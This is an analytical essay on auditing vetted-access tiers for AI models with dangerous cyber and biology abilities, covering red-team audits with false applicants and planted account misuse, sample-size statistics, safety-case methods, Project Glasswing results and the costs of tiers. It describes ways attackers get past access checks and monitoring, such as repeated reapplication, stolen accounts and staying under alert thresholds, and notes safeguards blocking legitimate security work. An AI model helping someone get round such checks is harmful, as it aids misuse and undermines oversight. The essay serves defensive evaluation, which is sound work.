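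On November 5, 2026, the U.S. government issued a stricter policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from officially approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). It doesn't cover buyers without federal money, and NTI wants Congress to close that gap (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*).

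### An audit procedure for an AI program

EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a good model for an audit. EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium, planned to invent customers with different characteristics, send their orders through the suppliers' normal channels and brief the industry with an anonymized report. It consulted suppliers and law enforcement on the design. An AI developer could do the same in six steps:

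1. Write down, for each access tier, which applicants the check should stop and what failure rate would be unacceptable. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set such a target for DNA: by 2030, 90 percent of suppliers should catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests.
2. Send authorized false applicants through the ordinary application form without telling the reviewers.
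3. Pick approved members at random and check them again from scratch.
4. Have testers misuse approved accounts, against systems the developer owns, and time how long it takes someone to notice.
5. Fix what failed and run the same test again, since the DNA suppliers failed the second time too.
6. Publish the rates.

The people who designed the checks shouldn't audit them. Shah and colleagues recommend separating red teams from the people who build the defenses, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

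Each false applicant should lie about only one thing, so that the developer learns which of the seven parts of the claim its reviewers miss. One might be a bookkeeper at a real testing firm, another a tester whose certification has lapsed, and another an impostor using a real hospital's registration number. If one of them gets in, the developer should switch off the account before it unlocks anything, just as GAO refused its packages.

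GAO has legal authority to run covert investigations, and the DNA team had the FBI's approval. A private developer has neither, and forging a passport is a crime even when the purpose is to test a vetting system. The developer can avoid most of the legal risk by using testers who present their own documents and lie only about their work, and by getting consent from any company whose name they use. Tests with forged documents are better left to government-backed trials like the ones that measured ID software.

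The audit should include honest applicants with little on file, such as the 19-year-old bug hunter, to catch reviewers who reject too many people. The developer can also copy the design of the shell-company study by sending in pairs of applications that differ only in one warning sign, such as a firm registered last month. If reviewers approve both versions equally often, they aren't weighing that risk.

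Re-checking approved members finds people who no longer qualify. The developer could phone a member's employer, ask for a current client contract and request a new selfie. If it re-checks 300 of 10,000 members and three no longer qualify, its best estimate is that 1 percent of all members no longer qualify. The true figure is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 percent, or 20 to 290 people.

Some members won't answer, and this can add more uncertainty than sampling error. Findley and colleagues got no reply to about six in ten requests, and found non-response one of the hardest things to interpret. If 30 of the 300 members never reply, the share who no longer qualify could be anywhere from 1 to 11 percent, depending on how many of the 30 still qualify, before allowing for sampling error. A developer should report the silent members separately and suspend their access until they respond.

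Planted misuse should cover different kinds of attacker. A tester imitating an account thief logs in from a new place and starts a new kind of work. A tester imitating a reseller works around the clock on unrelated targets. A tester imitating an insider behaves normally but asks for a single exploit against a hospital that the firm has no contract with. The insider test needs a dummy hospital and the cooperation of one manager at the firm, and it also shows whether the firm notices and reports the request.

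For each attempt, the developer should record the time until an automatic alert, until a person reads it and until the account closes. It should also record what the tester had obtained by then, which is the most useful measure. A response within an hour is too late if the tester got the exploit in the first ten minutes. These results will probably make the system look better than it is, because real attackers may put in more effort than the testers and try things the testers didn't think of.

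Publishing the results could help attackers choose a target. Joshua and colleagues want suppliers' disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't tell which company would let an order through. Edison and colleagues waited over 90 days after warning the suppliers before publishing, and GAO kept some details of its 2022 test in a restricted version. A developer could likewise publish the overall rates after fixing the weaknesses, and show the details only to whoever assesses its safety case.

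None of these results appears to be public for any trusted-access program at Anthropic or OpenAI. The table lists the nearest things.

| Measure | What a developer should publish | Closest public information in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False applicants | How many applied and how many got in, by tier and type of lie | OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework suggests counting the accounts a red-teamer can create undetected |
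| Re-checks | Sample size, failures and non-responses | OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue members in August without giving a count |
| Planted misuse | Time to alert, review and closure, and what the tester obtained | Anthropic has described how long one real investigation took |
| Program totals | Approvals, rejections, removals and successful appeals | Anthropic's ban and appeal counts, for all users together |

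### How many tests are enough

A single failure can prove that a vetting system can be beaten, as when GAO obtained a license for a company that existed only on paper. But a small test gives only a rough idea of how often the system fails. If testers get through in one of three attempts, as in 2016, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 90 percent.

Small tests without any failures are easy to overrate. Suppose a developer sends 30 false applicants and its reviewers reject all of them. If the true pass rate were 10 percent, the chance of 30 rejections in a row would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, which is about 4 percent. That's unlikely but possible. The highest pass rate that would still produce 30 rejections at least 5 percent of the time is 9.5 percent. With 95 percent confidence, then, the developer can rule out only rates above roughly 10 percent. (Dividing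 three by the number of tests, the shortcut used for the pathogen laboratories in "Malicious insiders in approved organizations", gives nearly the same answer.)

| Claim the developer wants to support | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of false applicants pass | 29 |
| Fewer than 5% | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 |

If even one of the 30 gets in, the upper limit rises to about 15 percent.

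These figures assume that each test is an independent draw from the kinds of false applicant the developer will actually face. Thirty applications that one red team writes in one afternoon, all with the same type of invented client report, are closer to one test repeated 30 times. A developer that can run 60 tests would probably learn more from trying six different lies ten times each than from trying one lie 60 times, although it would have only a rough estimate of how often each lie succeeds.

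A safety case should use the upper limit on the failure rate, not the observed rate of zero, because as many as 19 of 200 malicious applicants could get in.

### An example with 10,000 approved users

Every figure in this example is invented. A program has approved 10,000 people. Its applicants included 200 people with malicious plans, and 5 percent of those passed vetting. Thieves or colleagues of the approved users use 0.5 percent of the accounts. One in 2,000 approved people is an insider who looks honest but misuses the access.

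| How the account ended up in the wrong hands | Calculation | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious applicant passed the check | 5% of 200 | 10 |
| Someone stole or shared the account | 0.5% of 10,000 | 50 |
| An approved insider misuses it | 10,000 ÷ 2,000 | 5 |
| Total | | 65 |

The claim "our users are vetted professionals" is true of 9,935 accounts, or 99.35 percent. A developer could print that figure in a safety case with a clear conscience, and 65 accounts would still be in the wrong hands. (The sum assumes that no account falls into two rows.)

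Breaking the total down helps the developer decide what to fix. A better document check that halves the pass rate would remove five bad accounts, while halving theft and sharing would remove 25. But the 65 people aren't equally dangerous, since most shared accounts probably go to a colleague in a hurry. If only one in ten of the stolen or shared accounts reaches someone who intends harm, that row shrinks to five, the total drops to 20, and malicious applicants become the largest group. The developer would have to look at what people do with shared accounts to know which total to use.

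Tests with false applicants can measure the 5 percent pass rate, but not how many real attackers apply. If 2,000 attackers had applied instead of 200, the same check would have let in 100. Thefts are also hard to count, because the developer sees only the cases it discovers. The insider rate is the weakest guess, for reasons given in the previous section.

Detecting misuse reduces the harm but doesn't make the claim about users any more accurate. The next table adds an invented probability that monitoring stops a misused account before it causes serious harm. It shows the chance that at least one account causes such harm, for all 65 accounts and for the 20 whose users mean harm.

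| Share of misused accounts stopped in time | Expected misses, of 65 | Chance of at least one miss, of 65 | Expected misses, of 20 | Chance of at least one miss, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | Nearly 100% | 4 | 99% |
| 95% | 3.25 | 96% | 1 | 64% |
| 99% | 0.65 | 48% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.065 | 6% | 0.02 | 2% |

At 95 percent, about three misses a year may be tolerable if each leads to the theft of one company's customer list, but even the 99 percent row is alarming if a miss could cause a regional blackout.

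The table also assumes that the misses are independent, and they may not be. A criminal group that works out how to stay below the alert threshold can do the same in every account it holds, so monitoring might miss all ten at once.

How quickly the developer finds and closes misused accounts also matters. Suppose 65 accounts end up with the wrong people over a year, spread evenly. If the developer takes six months on average to find and close each one, about 32 are open at any time. If it takes a week, about one is. Closing accounts faster helps much more against resellers than against someone who needs a single answer.

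### Why a small chance grows with repeated attempts

A false applicant can improve their odds by reapplying, just as someone with a stack of forged IDs can by trying one after another (see "Checking who a customer is"). Anthropic's seven-day wait before reapplying would in principle allow 52 attempts a year. If each has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that all 52 fail is 0.98^52, or about 35 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent.

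A RAND study of DNA screening in the European Union assumes that attackers will keep trying and may turn to suppliers elsewhere. AI developers should make the same assumption.

As with the forged IDs, though, the attempts probably aren't independent. A reviewer who sees the same firm return for the ninth time with different certificates ought to become suspicious. The odds may also depend on the attacker rather than on luck. If 2 percent of attackers have a convincing front company that always passes and the rest always fail, the chance that an attacker gets through is still 2 percent after 52 attempts.

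Attackers can also learn from each rejection. Suppose an attacker's chance of getting in is 2 percent on the first attempt and rises by one percentage point with each further attempt. After ten attempts, the attacker has a 49 percent chance of having got in, compared with 18 percent if the chance per attempt had stayed at 2 percent.

So the real figure for a year of trying could be anywhere from 2 percent to nearly 100 percent, and the 65 percent is only a reference point. To narrow the range, some of the false applicants in the audit should reapply after each rejection, using what they have learned. The developer could then measure directly how many attempts it takes to get approved.

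Besides comparing each application with earlier ones, a developer can limit the number of attempts. Allowing each organization four a year would cut the 65 percent to about 8 percent, if the attacker couldn't come back under another name. An honest firm that uploaded the wrong file would rarely need more than four. But a criminal with several registered companies would get four attempts for each, so the limit has to apply to the people behind the companies.

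### From test results to a safety case

*Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2025, gives developers a general five-step process. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they should stop, and then describes the safeguards it plans to use. It collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and justifies why the evidence and the plan are enough. The guidance treats controls on who can use a model as a separate kind of safeguard from those that limit what the model will do and those that keep the other two kinds working.

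For a vetting program, the first step is the most likely to change what a developer does. A requirement such as "only professionals have access" can't be tested because it doesn't set a limit on exceptions. A testable version would be "Fewer than 5 percent of false applicants reach the Red Team tier, and we close a misused account within a day." A trial with 59 false applicants would be enough to support the first half with 95 percent confidence, if none of them reached the tier. The guidance lets developers choose such numbers, so an outside assessor should ask why they chose them.

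*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues, illustrates in detail how to use test results to estimate risk. In its example, a red team measures how much effort it takes to get around a developer's safeguards. The developer enters this measurement into a model of how many people would attempt a large-scale harm, how much the extra effort would deter them, and how much the AI would help those who persist. The result is an estimate of how much the AI adds to the risk of that harm, which the developer compares with a threshold it set beforehand.

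After release, the developer keeps testing and updating the estimate, and must be able to react before the risk passes the threshold. The example allows one month for this, a figure Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. A real developer would use however long it conservatively expects to need.

The same approach works for vetting if the red team measures the time and money needed to get an account approved as well as to jailbreak the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers need three weeks and $5,000 on average to get a false firm approved, and that monitoring closes a misused account after four days. An attack that takes 20 days of work with the model would then need five accounts, which would take 15 weeks and $25,000 if the attacker gets them one after another. That would deter nearly every bored teenager and some criminals, but not an intelligence service. If the attack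 needs the model for only an afternoon, one account is enough, and monitoring adds nothing to the time or money required.

Clymer and colleagues' method combines failures that a developer would otherwise report separately. Weak admission checks with fast monitoring might cost an attacker as much as strict checks with slow monitoring, and the developer can see which is cheaper to improve. The method also gives the developer a reason to watch the market for accounts. If approved accounts went on sale for $500, the price of the attack in this example would fall by 90 percent, even though the developer's checks and test results hadn't changed.

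The weak point in these estimates is inferring risk from the effort an attacker needs. A red team can find out that an account costs $5,000, but nobody has good data on how many people want to attack a power grid and would give up at that price. Shah and colleagues concede that current red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. A developer can partly work around the problem by calculating the risk under a pessimistic, a middling and an optimistic guess. If all three results stay under the threshold, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If only the optimistic one does, the argument depends on that guess being right.

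The developer should also state in the safety case, in advance, which results would make it close a tier, for example two of 60 false applicants reaching exploit access, or a planted insider working undetected for a week. Otherwise it will have to decide after a bad result, when thousands of paying customers are already using the tier.

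## What vetting costs and how long it helps

A vetting program can pass every test in the last section and still be a bad idea. It may block more honest work than misuse, or restrict access to an ability that anyone can get by downloading another model.

### The case for tiers

If a developer refuses dangerous requests from everyone, it denies help to defenders as well as attackers. If it releases the model without restrictions, attackers may gain more than defenders, because many defenders lack the staff to use the model or fix what it finds. Access tiers are meant to help defenders more than refusal would while helping attackers less than open release would. Researchers call this differential access. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the policy institute IAPS, uses the term for Project Glasswing, which at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to "a few major technology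 companies".

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. For a user with no approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks for a user with Defense Access and none for a user with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Defense Access helped very little on this test, probably because the tasks look more like attacks than like the work that tier is for.

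Wybitul argues that the case for access tiers gets stronger as models improve, because the same knowledge becomes more useful to professionals and more dangerous in the wrong hands. He estimates that an identity check costs under $2 per user. Most of a developer's costs probably come from the staff time needed to review a testing firm's certifications and client references.

The comparison with open release is less certain. Even if the checks and filters work, it depends on attackers being unable to get the same ability elsewhere until defenders have fixed their software.

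An access program can protect organizations it doesn't admit. If Microsoft, one of Glasswing's launch partners, fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital outside the program gets the patch too. This is a good reason to start with companies whose software many others use. But Microsoft won't look for flaws in the hospital's own patient portal.

### What Project Glasswing found and how much got fixed

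Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Its own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated critical or high severity.

The partner figure comes from a survey that covered only some of the partners, so Anthropic considers it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic is right that the figure is too low, but the multiple is a guess. Partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer, in which case scaling up from their answers would exaggerate the total.

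Anthropic gave no figure for how many of the 129,000 the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't count the fixes either, because companies like Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without crediting the program. The best public evidence on fixes comes from narrower counts.

| Who looked for flaws | What they found | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, April–July | At least 129,000 verified flaws | No total published |
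| Mozilla, testing Mythos Preview | 271 flaws | 271 |
| Anthropic, scanning open-source software, to November 2 | 37,966 candidates, of which it reported 5,087 | 629 |
| Companies using Claude Security with the public model Opus 4.7, over three weeks | Not given | More than 2,100 |

The Mozilla figure comes from Anthropic's update after the first month, and the Claude Security figure from CyberScoop.

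Outsiders can check only the open-source row. Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12 percent. That rate is a little unfair to the maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) because many of the reports are recent, so the older reports make a better test. When the dashboard was a day old, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its figures to a security mailing list. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had patched 97. Even if all 629 fixes known in November were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed at most 39 percent of them in more than five months.

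The security company VulnCheck judges the project much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes against all 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. But KIberblick found that the 217 are only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard counts every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix. The 37,966 findings also include tens of thousands of candidates that Anthropic never reported, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its article is partly an advertisement.

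VulnCheck is more convincing about the burden on maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates, and Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that review, some because the projects had asked for unreviewed findings. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Since late October they have required low- and medium-severity reports to be made in public, because so many were arriving from all sources.

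VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and so doubts that the flaws are dangerous. The low count is weak evidence either way, because it could mean that the flaws were useless to attackers or that defenders fixed them in time.

Notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). Epoch AI (2026), which published that analysis, later revised the pre-Mythos record upward and noted that some of the rise may come from more people looking for bugs.

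It's hard to tell how much of this required a restricted model. Companies fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model anyone could buy. They were mostly fixing code they controlled, with paid staff, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. So who owns the code may matter more than which model found the flaw. Anthropic (2026) concluded in October that the partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

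### Who bears the costs

Vetting disrupts legitimate work most for honest people without credentials. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might divert some legitimate security work. Students on Claude's free plan can't apply for verification at all, and some paying customers fail the identity check. Where a country doesn't issue the certificates a developer asks for, Wybitul suggests approving researchers manually in the meantime.

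Vetted customers give up privacy. Their real names are linked to their requests, which Wybitul concedes creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. In mid-2026, customers whose contracts ruled out data storage had to set up a separate workspace that allowed it before they could join Anthropic's program, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A penetration tester's prompts can describe unfixed holes in a client's systems, so leaked logs would be unusually useful to a criminal.

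Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, warns of fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Hurel, writing in her own name, doesn't object to access tiers as such. She asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what someone excluded by them can do about it.

She uses "fragmentation" to mean that every developer invents its own rules. Some security researchers don't know what their access allows them to test. Outside evaluators have a similar problem, since the EU's code of practice calls for developers to give them "appropriate access" without defining the term.

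Exclusion falls mainly on countries other than the United States. The June export controls showed American allies that they could lose access to a model overnight. Hurel expects such countries to invest in their own models or build on Chinese open-weight ones, as Singapore's national program has done with Alibaba's Qwen. This partly defeats the purpose of vetting, because a customer who switches to a downloaded model is no longer subject to any developer's checks or logging.

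Hurel uses "capture" to mean a government shaping what a developer offers. A developer that negotiates alone has no common standard to point to when officials press it, and one that has just been designated a supply-chain risk has little room to refuse. Hurel proposes shared, published criteria for access. She admits that standards bodies are slow, so she would start with a minimum set of disclosure rules.

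Developers also gain power over other companies. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while their smaller rivals had to wait. When Anthropic gave the security company ArmorCode verified access in August, that alone made the news (Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Anthropic also offers its own security product, Claude Security, so it may be vetting its competitors.

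Anthropic has answered the complaint about exclusion mostly with money and free services. At Glasswing's launch, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) describes free scans for projects that sign up. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* (2026) covers a fund for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. As of June, Anthropic planned to keep admitting organizations in the US and overseas.

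These programs help people who were left out, but Anthropic still chooses whom to help. At launch, it suggested that an independent body might be the right long-term home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide who is admitted, which would do more to address market power than another donation would.

### How long restricting a model makes a difference

The full restriction on Mythos-class models lasted only two months. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that by May 28 Anthropic planned to release models of similar ability to everyone within weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Since then, it has restricted only the dangerous abilities.

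Competitors limit how long vetting can help. Anthropic predicted that other developers could have models with similar cyber abilities within six to 12 months, according to SecurityBrief US. The prediction probably dates from spring 2026, which would put the six-month mark around the end of that year.

Open-weight models matter most, because nobody can vet the people who download them. Hurel writes that the gap between them and the best closed models has narrowed sharply and that some are catching up on cyber benchmarks, but that closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about exploits. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models still didn't match the top American ones in August. The common claim that open models are "months behind" rests on evidence that Hurel considers disputed. The value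 of every access tier depends on the size of this gap, but no public test appears to have measured it in late 2026 for either cyber or biology.

The gap also differs by task, and for simple security work there may be none left. Even a small, older Claude model could write the exploit that led to the June export controls, and the programmer whom Claude's filters interrupted in November finished the job with an open-weight model.

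If the best open models match today's restricted ones in five months, then going by the May reports, maintainers would still have left at least three in five of the reported open-source flaws unpatched by the time attackers had equally capable models. Other people may also find the same flaws well before then. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, though some of the entries may duplicate Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck believes that the longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely someone else is to report it first. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, criminals can find them too.

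Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, so a head start has to last until slower defenses are ready. The new American rules on DNA orders, for example, will take most of a year to phase in, so a lead of a few months wouldn't be enough. An attacker still has to do laboratory work, which gives some protection regardless of vetting.

People who think a head start is enough point out that a fixed flaw stays fixed, and that each stronger model gives defenders a new lead. Anthropic hopes for "a durable advantage". Critics reply that once an open model can do the same work, criminals can download it, and vetting then mostly burdens honest users, such as a bug hunter waiting for a reviewer to read her application.

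Both are probably right about different software. A company like Mozilla can use even a short lead because it controls its code and has people to fix it. A volunteer project with 30 unread reports gains much less from the same few months, and paying someone to read those reports might protect it better than stricter checks on who can use the model.

### When to widen, keep or drop a tier

A developer can decide how long to keep vetting users for each tier by testing the best open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, on that tier's tasks every three months and comparing the results with the restricted model's.

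- Keep the tier while the restricted model does clearly better and the approved users are turning their access into fixes.
- Widen it when qualified defenders are still shut out and open models are likely to catch up before those defenders can fix their systems.
- Drop the vetting requirement when an open model does about as well on the same tasks. The usage policy and the monitoring can stay, since they cost honest users less than an application does.

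On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 tasks without interference from safeguards. If the best open model completed ten, Red Team vetting would still be withholding a great deal of capability, but if it completed 32, vetting would mostly be delaying testers. Under the second rule, if defenders need six months to fix their systems and open models will catch up in four, the developer should have widened the tier two months ago.

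Developers should be slower to drop vetting in biology, because they can't reverse a mistake there. They should wait until several independent tests, not just one benchmark, show that an open model has caught up. Some of those tests should measure whether the model helps people with real laboratory work.
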